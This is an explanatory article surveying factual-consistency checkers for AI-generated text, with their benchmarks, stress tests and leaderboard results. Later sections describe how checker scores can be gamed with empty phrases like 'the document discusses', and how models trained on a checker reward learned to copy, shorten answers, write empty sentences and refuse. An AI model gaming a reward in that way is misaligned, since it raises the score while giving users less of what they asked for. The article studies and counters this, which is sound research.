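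To generate harder examples, Lei and colleagues extract a chain of three or four links from a document's graph and have GPT-4o write a claim that covers the whole chain. For an unsupported example, GPT-4o removes one of the links from the document. No model has to judge whether the claim is supported, so errors in such judgments do not end up in the training labels. However, no step checks that the edited document no longer supports the claim. Given how often MiniCheck's shortened articles still supported the claim, some of the "unsupported" labels are probably wrong.

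Lei and colleagues added 2,068 such examples to MiniCheck's training data, along with 14,646 from question-answering datasets that require several steps. On the eleven datasets, with thresholds tuned for each, the gains over the equivalent MiniCheck models were 1.0 point for RoBERTa, 1.2 for Flan-T5 and 3.1 for DeBERTa. The DeBERTa version scored 77.2%, ahead of the best MiniCheck model in the comparison (75.5%) and GPT-4o (75.9%), although GPT-4o did not have tuned thresholds. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

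### Removing one piece of the evidence

A checker can accept a claim because the source is on the same topic and shares words with the claim, without combining any evidence. Lei and colleagues tested for this with supported WiCE claims that need at least two source sentences. For each claim, they made a second version of the source that lacked part of the evidence. A checker gets the pair right if it accepts the claim with the full source and rejects it with the incomplete one.

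The table gives the results in per cent. The first column is calculated from the published figures.

| Checker | Accepts the claim with the full source | Gets the pair right |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 76 | 14 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 71 | 24 |
| FactCG (RoBERTa) | 45 | 24 |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 70 | 27 |
| FactCG (DeBERTa) | 76 | 34 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 78 | 29 |
| FactCG (Flan-T5) | 71 | 32 |

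Tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25% of the pairs right. AlignScore does worse because it usually accepts the claim both times, and even the best checker gets only a third right. The longer chains helped DeBERTa and, slightly, Flan-T5. Lei and colleagues also report an improvement for RoBERTa, because it changes its verdict more often on the claims it first accepts. But it initially accepts far fewer claims and gets no more pairs right.

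Some verdicts counted as failures may be correct, since other sentences in the damaged source could still support the claim. But the results are poor for models that score 66% to 81% on WiCE in the benchmark. High benchmark scores therefore do not show that a checker can combine evidence. The MiniCheck paper notes that its datasets do not require evidence from widely separated passages.

### Writing out the reasoning

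The checkers described so far return only a score. Others generate written reasoning first, so they can list the separate facts before drawing a conclusion from them.

Bergeron and colleagues trained HalluGuard, a model with 4 billion parameters, on claims about web documents. A language model first rewrote about 86,000 documents in various styles and wrote one claim for each, half of them supported by the document. Two models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, then judged each claim and gave their reasoning and a justification. After filtering out unreliable cases, the researchers trained HalluGuard to prefer the larger model's answers.

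HalluGuard scored 75.7% on the eleven datasets, compared with 73.8% for Qwen3-4B, the model it was built on. Almost all of the gain came from WiCE (11.2 points) and ClaimVerify (8.8 points). The average gain on the other nine datasets was 0.1 points. WiCE and ClaimVerify have the longest sources of the original ten, so the training may mainly have helped the model find evidence in long texts.

HalluGuard fell to 67.6% with its written reasoning turned off, and lost almost 22 points on RAGTruth. But it had learned to reason before answering, so the drop does not show how well a model trained to answer directly would do.

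With reasoning, it scored 84.0% on RAGTruth, the same as a 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck. It accepted 91% of the supported claims and caught 78% of the unsupported ones. But unsupported claims are so rare in RAGTruth that only 984 of the 2,380 claims it flagged (41%) were unsupported.

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to check claims. They had GPT-4o-mini write reasoning and a verdict for the 30,400 claims in LLM-AggreFact's development data, and trained on the 24,100 where its verdict matched the human label. ThinknCheck scored 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. The lead is small, and ThinknCheck had the advantage of training on claims from the same datasets as the test.

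The same model trained on the same claims without the reasoning scored 57.5%. Rao and colleagues attribute the 20.6-point difference to the reasoning, but 57.5% is surprisingly low. It is less than two points above the untrained Gemma model, while MiniCheck's RoBERTa, with about a third of the parameters and no written reasoning, reached 72.7% on the original ten datasets. The version without reasoning may have trained badly, since it scored 21.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

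Prompting the untrained Gemma model to reason step by step instead of answering directly lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and formatting also lowered the trained model's score, from 78.1% to 74.2%. The model had learned to accept claims that reuse phrases from the source, the same weakness that Falke and colleagues suspected in 2019.

ThinknCheck was most accurate with medium-length reasoning. When its reasoning was very short, it tended to accept claims because they shared wording with the source, and when it was very long, it rejected too many supported claims. This may be because hard claims lead to long reasoning, so shortening it would not necessarily help. Failure to combine evidence was still one of its main errors on LLM-AggreFact, almost as common as being misled by shared wording.

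Arithmetic remained difficult too. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into claims that can be checked against the text only by doing a calculation. ThinknCheck classified 52.2% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained further on scientific and arithmetic data, including 398 of these claims, reached 61.0%.

### Checking parts of the source, then all of it

MiniCheck, FactCG and AlignScore all read long sources in chunks and keep the highest score, so they cannot combine facts from different chunks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, add a second pass over the whole source. Their example is a set of rules for a subscription:

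- Only the free-trial plan is eligible for the promotional extension.
- Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
- The free trial lasts 14 days.
- Eligible users may request one promotional extension of seven days.

Only the first, second and fourth rules together support the claim that verified new users can get a one-time, seven-day extension of the free trial. A checker that processes two neighbouring rules at a time never has all three, so it finds no support for the claim.

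RT4CHART handles the claim in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It compares each claim with overlapping windows of the source, normally 25 sentences long. If any window contradicts the claim, the provisional label is contradicted. Otherwise, one supporting window is enough for entailed, and if there is none the label is "not in context".
3. The model judges the claim again with the whole source. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that window, but the model has to find the evidence afresh.
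4. A single contradicted or unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as faulty.

The second pass corrects the verdict on the free-trial extension. It can also reverse a "supported" verdict if a sentence elsewhere changes the meaning, as Trippler's concession about the weather does.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on relabelled answers from RAGTruth, not on LLM-AggreFact. The table shows results for RAGTruth++, a set of 408 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an error, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the checker flags.

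| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's commercial checker | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt for the whole answer | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini, windows only | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini, both passes | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7, both passes | 0.808 | 0.983 | 0.887 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the improvement over Vectara's checker, from 0.424 to 0.776. Most of the gain comes from using GPT-4o mini, which reaches 0.727 with a single prompt. The windows add 0.013, no more than the variation between repeated runs, and the second pass adds 0.036. The windows help much more with locating the faulty words, where the full system's F1 was 0.404 and the single prompt's was 0.081.

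Unlike in the free-trial example, the second pass seems mainly to catch errors that the first pass over the windows missed. Rescuing claims whose support was spread across windows would have reduced false alarms and raised precision, but precision fell slightly and recall rose. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, recall rose from 0.881 to 0.920 and precision fell from 0.811 to 0.781, leaving F1 unchanged at 0.845. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GLM-4.7 lowered F1 on that set to 0.795, because GLM-4.7 flagged almost every faulty answer but also many more correct ones.

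## Stress tests: paraphrase, long documents and padded text

A benchmark score measures how often a checker agrees with human labels, but not what the checker's verdicts depend on. To find that out, researchers change a text in a known way and compare the checker's scores before and after. Those scores should change only if the facts do, not if the same facts are reworded.

An early study, *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020), tested only the first half of this principle. It inserted one, two or three errors into human-written summaries and checked whether scores fell. On BBC summaries, a version of ROUGE that compares the summary with the article rose from 9.3 to 9.6 after three errors that did not involve names. FEQA, the question-answering checker, fell from 27.9 to 15.8 after three wrong names but only to 26.1 after three errors of other kinds. On 250 BBC summaries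 with real errors, FEQA's scores did not correlate significantly with the human judgements. Passing a test with inserted errors is therefore a minimum requirement. Later studies added the other half of the principle by testing harmless changes of wording.

### When shared wording gives the answer away

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, first measured how far a checker could get without understanding the texts. They trained a small neural network on surface features, such as the share of the summary's word pairs and names that occur in the source, the share of new words, and the ratio of the two lengths. They then used its predictions to sort other labelled texts by difficulty:

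- **Easy:** the network was confident and right.
- **Hard:** the network was confident and wrong.
- **Medium:** the network was unsure.

A supported claim in entirely new words would probably be hard, and so would a sentence copied from the source with one wrong detail.

All six checkers in the study did best on the easy texts. QuestEval and the histogram version of SummaC dropped sharply on the others. MiniCheck, GPT-4o-mini and UniEval, a T5 model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary's quality, held up better but still did poorly on the hard texts. Labeling mistakes may explain some of that drop. If an annotator mislabeled an obvious case, the network would confidently disagree with the label, and the text would be counted as hard.

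Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, looked at word overlap directly. They ran five checkers on the validation data of LLM-AggreFact: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, two of the original MiniCheck models and their larger successor, MiniCheck-7B. They grouped the claims by the share of each claim's word pairs that occur in the source.

The checkers rejected many supported claims when overlap was low, which put good paraphrases at a disadvantage, and accepted many unsupported claims when overlap was high. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. Falke and colleagues suspected this weakness in 2019, and GPT-4-turbo still had it.

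Comparing two text generators with such a checker tends to favour the one that copies more. The checker is also most likely to miss the kind of errors that remain in that generator's output.

### Corrections against harmless rewrites

Overlap and difficulty may be correlated for other reasons, so a controlled comparison is more convincing. Ramprasad and Wallace used GenAudit, a dataset in which people had corrected faulty summaries with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the faulty summaries without changing the meaning, for example by paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms. A good checker should score the corrected summary higher than the faulty one, and the rewritten summary about the same as the faulty one.

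Only GPT-4o-mini's scores consistently changed after corrections and held steady after harmless rewrites. QuestEval's and SummaC's scores hardly changed after corrections. UniEval's and AlignScore's scores did change, but they also changed after harmless rewrites, sometimes by more than after a real correction.

One of the edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source to the faulty summary. For every checker except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. SummaC and AlignScore average the scores of a summary's sentences, so adding a high-scoring sentence raises the result. For example, if one sentence scores 0.9 and a false one scores 0.1, the mean is 0.50. Adding a copied sentence that scores 1.0 raises the mean to 0.67, even though the false sentence remains. The new mean is a fair estimate of how much of the summary is supported,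 but it is misleading as a verdict on whether the summary is grounded.

Rewriting summary sentences with negation often lowered their MiniCheck and UniEval scores, although the meaning stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini was affected less. For example, "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" was rewritten to say that the author "did not realize" the test "was not on the day they thought".

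Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the rewrites, so some may have introduced errors that a checker was right to penalise.

### Judges that already know the answer

GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable checker in these tests, but like other LLM judges, it can rely on information from its training instead of the source.

To measure this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset of factual claims from Wikipedia and false versions of them. Each false claim comes with a source altered to support it. In the George Harrison example, a source that dated the album's release to 1978 would support a summary that gave 1978 but not one that gave the real date, 1968.

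GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher than the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, and in about 3% when the source was altered. The average gap between the two scores was also smaller with altered sources.

The judge's prior knowledge affects both figures, so they don't quite compare its performance with and without that knowledge. When the source is accurate, the unsupported summary is also false, so prior knowledge favors the right verdict and helps keep the error rate at 0.2%, but it favors the wrong verdict when the source is altered. The 3% error rate for altered sources is still low, but it counts only pairs that the judge put in the wrong order. It leaves out cases where a true, unsupported summary scores below the supported one and still passes the threshold, which can also happen.

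In the study by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o tended to overlook true additions, which suggests that this happens. The problem also affects judges that compare an answer with a reference answer instead of a source, which is the subject of *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge in that role. It also suggests that newer models may be no better, but this is a guess based on GPT-5.2's results in other tests.

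The risk is greatest when the source differs from what the model learned in training. Examples include fiction, myths, disputed claims and recently changed facts, such as a company's new refund policy if the model was trained on the old one.

### Long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the rewriting test on much longer sources. They used human-written summaries from three collections:

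- 260 summaries of science fiction stories (SQuALITY), with sources of about 6,100 tokens on average
- 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights (LexAbSumm), about 10,800 tokens
- 100 answers based on several computer science papers (ScholarQABench), about 14,700 tokens

GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, shortening it, replacing words with synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, introducing negations that should preserve the meaning, and adding an unrelated sentence from the source.

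Most checkers cannot take in such long sources, so Mujahid and colleagues first retrieved the relevant passages. For each summary sentence s, they found the K source sentences with the most similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They added w neighbouring sentences on each side, ran the checker on every passage and kept the highest score:

score(s) = max over k = 1, …, K of M(s, dₖ),

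where dₖ is the k-th passage and M is the checker. The score of a summary is the mean over its sentences, as in SummaC. MiniCheck-7B can read 32,000 tokens, so it received the whole document.

Legal summaries were the hardest for the checkers. The table shows the mean scores for the originals and four of the rewrites. BARTScore is the probability that a summarisation model would produce the summary from the source.

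| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC, best sentence | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC, histogram | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

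Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore's scores by 0.14 points and those of the histogram version of SummaC by 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the average legal summary would pass AlignScore as originally worded but fail once paraphrased. MiniCheck and UniEval scores were stable except under negation, which cut both by more than half. Negation also sharply lowered their scores on the stories and the scientific answers.

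A stable score does not by itself show that a checker works, because a checker that returned the same number for every text would also be stable. BARTScore's scores hardly changed on the stories, but it gave the original summaries only 0.03, compared with 0.18 from AlignScore, so its scores had almost no room to fall.

The negation results are also doubtful, because it isn't clear that the rewrites kept the meaning. Mujahid and colleagues checked the rewrites with an entailment classifier, which compared each rewritten sentence with the original summary. It found contradictions in 54% to 68% of sentences in the negated summaries, compared with at most 5.2% for the other six rewrites. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can contradict the original on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning.

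Their printed example does not support this. The original says that a type of neural network learns from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite says that it does not. Many of the score reductions from MiniCheck and UniEval were probably correct. AlignScore's average on the stories rose from 0.18 to 0.20 after negation, so it may have missed real errors.

The validation of the other rewrites is also limited because it counted only contradictions, so it would have missed added details that the original neither supports nor contradicts. It used the same kind of model as several of the checkers being tested, and no person labelled the results. Still, faulty rewrites are unlikely to explain the large drops after simple paraphrasing, since the classifier found contradictions in only 0.4% of the paraphrased legal sentences.

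Mujahid and colleagues also found that, in the legal and story collections, summary sentences resembling many parts of the source tend to get lower scores. They infer that checkers are less reliable for general statements, whose evidence is scattered. But there are no human labels to confirm this, so the lower scores could also mean that general statements contain more errors.

### What a checker loses when it reads in chunks

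Scores in these tests depended heavily on how much surrounding text the model was given. On the legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 with single sentences to 0.64 with two neighbours on each side. On the story summaries, MiniCheck-7B's score rose from 0.15 with passages that included one neighbour on each side to 0.56 with the whole story. The higher scores are more plausible because people wrote these summaries from the full text, so most of the summary sentences should be supported.

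Godbole and Jia tested the effect with human labels. They ran MiniCheck-7B twice on claims with sources of more than 500 words, once with the whole source and once with chunks of about 500 tokens, keeping the highest chunk score. The table gives the results for four of the twelve datasets, in per cent.

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted: whole / chunks | Unsupported claims caught: whole / chunks | Balanced accuracy: whole / chunks |
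|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 84.4 / 63.3 | 86.5 / 90.6 | 85.5 / 76.9 |
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 80.9 / 71.5 | 82.7 / 85.9 | 81.8 / 78.7 |
| TofuEval, council meetings | 90.6 / 82.0 | 63.7 / 69.6 | 77.1 / 75.8 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92.3 / 83.0 | 24.4 / 37.8 | 58.4 / 60.4 |

Chunking made the checker stricter on every dataset. The loss of context mattered more here than the risk that a false claim passes in one of many chunks. The checker accepted fewer supported claims and usually caught more unsupported ones. These effects partly cancelled out, so balanced accuracy often changed little. It rose on AggreFact-CNN and fell most, by almost nine points, on WiCE, whose claims often need evidence from several places on a long web page.

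To find out whether separated evidence was the cause, Godbole and Jia calculated how many of a claim's word pairs a reader loses by seeing only one chunk:

difference = overlap(whole source, claim) − max over chunks of overlap(chunk, claim),

where overlap is the share of the claim's word pairs that occur in the text. If the difference is zero, one chunk contains all the matching wording. If it is positive, the wording is spread over at least two chunks.

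When the difference was positive, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of claims in eight of eleven datasets. The opposite change affected fewer than 5% of claims in every dataset. When the difference was zero, verdicts changed for fewer than 10% of claims in nine of the eleven datasets. The measure needs no labels or model, so it is an easy way to find claims that a checker that uses chunking is likely to get wrong. It misses evidence that is worded differently from the claim.

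### Equal scores, different verdicts

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-7B had almost the same average on LLM-AggreFact, 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If each checker flags 100 claims and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The overlap was below 50% on five of their fourteen datasets and below 65% on nine, counting the four parts of RAGTruth separately. A developer who reads the flagged claims to see what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the checker.

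Two models can have nearly the same balanced accuracy even when one accepts more unsupported claims and the other rejects more supported ones. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 60.8%. MiniCheck-7B accepted 53% and caught 67%, for a balanced accuracy of 60.0%.

A text generator's measured error rate can also depend on the choice of checker. The table shows the error rates that people and three checkers found for one summariser on interviews from TofuEval. A summary counts as faulty if at least one of its sentences is unsupported.

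| Judge | Unsupported sentences | Faulty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo and the RoBERTa model had nearly the same balanced accuracy on this dataset, 68.5% and 68.8%, but one flagged less than half as many faulty summaries as the annotators, and the other flagged over 60% more.

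GPT-4-turbo is sometimes too strict, so a user can't correct its results by assuming that it is always lenient. On RAGTruth's answers to search questions, it flagged 21.0% of the sentences that Llama-2-70B had written, while the annotators flagged 3.6%. Checkers also tended to overestimate the error rates of small models more than those of large ones. On recent news in RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo overestimated the lowest error rate among the small models by 7.3 points and the lowest among the large models by 0.8 points.

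The checkers were somewhat more reliable at ranking text generators. When Godbole and Jia compared generators in pairs on eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs and MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%. Nearly all of these mistakes were about whether a difference was statistically significant, and the checkers almost never ranked a clearly worse generator above a better one.

Tuning the threshold on human labels improves the error rate estimates. For each part of RAGTruth, Godbole and Jia chose a threshold for MiniCheck-7B using the labelled output of one text generator, then estimated the error rates of the other five. They tried choosing the threshold to match the true error rate and choosing it to maximize balanced accuracy. The table shows how far off the estimates were on average, in percentage points.

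| Part of RAGTruth | Untuned | Tuned to match the error rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for balanced accuracy made every error-rate estimate worse. To see how this can happen, suppose 5% of claims are unsupported. A checker that correctly judges 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but it flags 4% of all claims rightly and 19% wrongly, so it estimates an error rate of 23%. A checker that accepts 97% of supported claims and catches only 40% of unsupported ones has a balanced accuracy of only 68.5%, but it flags 2% of all claims rightly and about 3% wrongly, so its estimate of about 5% is almost exactly right.

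A threshold that gives the right error rate can therefore give worse verdicts on individual claims, as happened with one of FActScore's checkers. Choosing the threshold also requires labelled examples of the same kind of text, and even with them, the estimates for business descriptions were off by up to 13 points. Leaving the threshold alone and correcting the measured rate afterwards was less consistent in Godbole and Jia's tests.

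### Raising the score with empty phrases

A writer can exploit a checker that responds to wording. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in each checker's highest-scoring summaries. From these they made the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a full sentence to claim that the summary is correct, roughly "The summary entails the information the document discusses".

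SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases alone over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding the phrases to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as a human correction did. This increase was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and those by much smaller ones. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave barely changed.

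The table shows four published examples, which Ramprasad and Wallace selected to illustrate the effect. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Checker | Claim | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim and phrase | Mean of the two separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, histogram | 147 people are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on 29 November 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
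| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding has benefits for confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is what averaging would give. The claim still scores as low as before, and the phrase only raises the mean. Requiring every sentence to pass would remove this advantage but cause more false rejections. For SummaC and AlignScore, the combined score is higher than the mean, so averaging does not fully explain it.

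Ramprasad and Wallace argue that a checker should handle such phrases even if no real summary contains them, because developers offer these checkers for any pair of source and text. The objection that real summaries lack such phrases is also weaker once a checker's score becomes a target, as it does on a public ranking or when developers use it to train a model.

### A checker as a training reward

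Checkers are attractive as rewards because they can score millions of texts without human labels. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model will learn whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the answer. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment classifier as the reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* and warned that summaries may become less informative or copy more from the source.

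In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a training reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that MiniCheck-7B accepted, given the retrieved passages. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lay in exact matches of five or more words. Before training, sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words were 3.7 times as likely to fail the check as those it copied. Checker bias doesn't explain all of this difference, since human annotators of RAGTruth also found 12.2% of self-written sentences unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

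If *c* is the share of copied sentences, and copied and self-written sentences pass at the rates *p* and *q*, then

reward = *q* + *c* × (*p* − *q*).

As long as *p* is larger than *q*, a model can raise its reward by copying more, without getting better at writing supported sentences.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward in three ways. The first used the reward alone, the second added a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and the third added a penalty for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. An "empty" sentence is one that MiniCheck accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All figures except word counts are percentages.

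| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Training on the reward alone brought the score close to 100%, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and the share of copied text nearly doubled. The drift penalty kept copying at its old level, but the model refused more questions and wrote more empty sentences. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused almost two thirds of the questions. In each case, the reward rose while the answers contained less of what the user had asked for.

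If a score measures only the share of supported sentences, empty but well-formed sentences have the same effect on it as nonsense like "the document discusses", and they are harder to filter out.

Pham and colleagues' remedy gives credit to a sentence only if the model did not copy it, MiniCheck does not judge it supported by the question alone, and the passages support it. The standard training method gives every sentence the credit of its whole answer, so a copied sentence gets more credit when the sentences around it are good. In their samples, the standard method reinforced 72% of the copied sentences that it affected, 76% of the well-supported self-written ones and 59% of the empty ones. The new method instead compares each sentence with all the others that the model wrote for the same question.

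Across four models and five sets of questions, the share of self-written sentences without support fell by a median of 38%, according to a separate LLM judge. The number of supported self-written sentences rose by a median of 46%, and none of the shortcuts returned. The 46% figure comes from a smaller MiniCheck model, which may share some biases with the one used in training. But people who checked answers by one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, also found that the share of unsupported sentences fell after training, from 33.2% to 24.8%.

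One drawback of the method is that the trained models refuse less often, even when the passages do not contain the answer. Another is that a close paraphrase of the source counts as the model's own writing, although the models produced fewer close paraphrases than before in most tests.

Another approach combines several checkers to reduce the effect of each one's mistakes. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, generate two similarly worded summaries of each document and score them with SummaC and a measure of sentence similarity. They train only on pairs where both measures prefer the same summary, and report more factually consistent summaries from both old and new models.

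Agreement between two checkers can remove mistakes that only one of them makes, but not a preference they share, such as one for copied wording. Pairing similarly worded answers should reduce that risk, but may not remove it. When Pham and colleagues trained on pairs of answers that copied almost equally, using MiniCheck to choose the better one, the share of copied text still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

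## The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard: close scores and disputed labels

When the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard opened in 2024, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck led it with 77.4%. By November 2026, decision models held the top five places, but the best of them was only two points higher. Hobbs and Hinson read these averages from the leaderboard on 9 November and rechecked them on 15 November:

| System | Developer | Parameters | Mean balanced accuracy |
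|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | not listed | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | not listed | 78.5 |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8 |

Across the eleven datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 79.45. One point separates first place from fifth, and the leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. Hobbs and Hinson's confidence interval for their own system on the same claims is about two points wide, so the order of the top five is weak evidence of which system is best.

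MiniCheck only checks grounding, but a decision model such as Jev answers any question with a fixed list of answers. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) describes how Jev works. The user sends the claim and the source as separate fields, along with a question and the allowed answers, such as "supported" and "not supported". Jev returns one of the answers and a probability for each allowed answer, for example 0.93 and 0.07.

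### GauntletScore: several readers and a fixed rule

Hobbs and Hinson's engine, GauntletScore, scored 79.51%, just above the highest average on the leaderboard at the time. They founded and own shares in Genstrata, the company that sells the engine. To limit bias in favor of their own product, they froze the engine before the test, committed in advance to a plan for when to stop, and ran each of the 29,320 test claims once. They also released the verdicts and the scoring script. But they have not released the code, prompts, thresholds or names of the underlying models, so outsiders can check the score but cannot repeat the run.

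The engine handles a claim in five steps:

1. A fast model works out what kind of claim it is and what needs checking.
2. Models from different companies, called readers, answer fixed-choice questions about each part of the claim. Readers A and B are decision models. Reader C, a general language model, is slower and more expensive, and the engine skips it if A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence.
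3. The engine stores every answer with its reader, its source and its strength.
4. A fixed Bayesian rule combines the answers. The claim holds only if its parts hold.
5. If the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides. A contradiction counts only if two readers find it.

The rule in step 4 starts from even odds that the source supports the claim and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each answer:

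odds = 1 × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ, where Lᵢ = P(answer i | supported) / P(answer i | unsupported).

The real ratios are secret, so this example uses invented ones. Two favourable answers with ratios of 4 and 3 give odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. A third answer with a ratio of 1/100 would bring that down to 11%. But the engine limits how far any one answer can move the result. With a limit of 1/5, the odds would fall only to 2.4 to 1, or 71%. The engine counts evidence from the same origin only once, because multiplying it in twice would make the probability too extreme.

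The 95% interval for the engine's score runs from 78.47 to 80.53, which includes nimble-v4-max's score of 79.45. The two scores differ by 0.06 points. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises the eleven-dataset average by 0.08 points, which is more than that difference. The engine's first place also depends on AggreFact-CNN, where it scored 76.5% and nimble-v4-max scored 67.6%. On the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 80.6% and the engine 79.8%.

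The engine clearly beat its two decision models, by 1.7 and 2.2 points, but not Reader C. On a sample of 2,992 test claims, the engine scored 80.0% and Reader C alone, with a single prompt, scored 79.6%. The interval for the difference is −0.7 to 1.4 points. Since the engine used Reader C on four claims in five, much of its advantage over the two decision models may come from adding a stronger model rather than from the Bayesian rule.

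### What the averages hide

The table shows the percentage of supported claims that the engine and its two decision models accepted, and the percentage of unsupported claims that they caught.

| Dataset | Accepted: engine | Accepted: A | Accepted: B | Caught: engine | Caught: A | Caught: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 95.0 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 57.9 | 36.8 | 33.3 |
| WiCE | 71.2 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 92.7 | 83.4 | 76.9 |
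| ExpertQA | 60.5 | 70.1 | 63.2 | 59.5 | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| Mean of all eleven | 81.9 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 77.2 | 66.6 | 66.3 |

On average, each decision model catches two thirds of the unsupported claims, but on AggreFact-CNN the two models catch only 37% and 33%. The claims in that dataset are summaries several sentences long, often with one wrong detail, such as two sides swapped or a wrong time. A model that judges the whole summary at once tends to accept it despite the error. The engine correctly judged 15 of these summaries that Reader A got wrong, eight of them because it checked the summary one sentence at a time.

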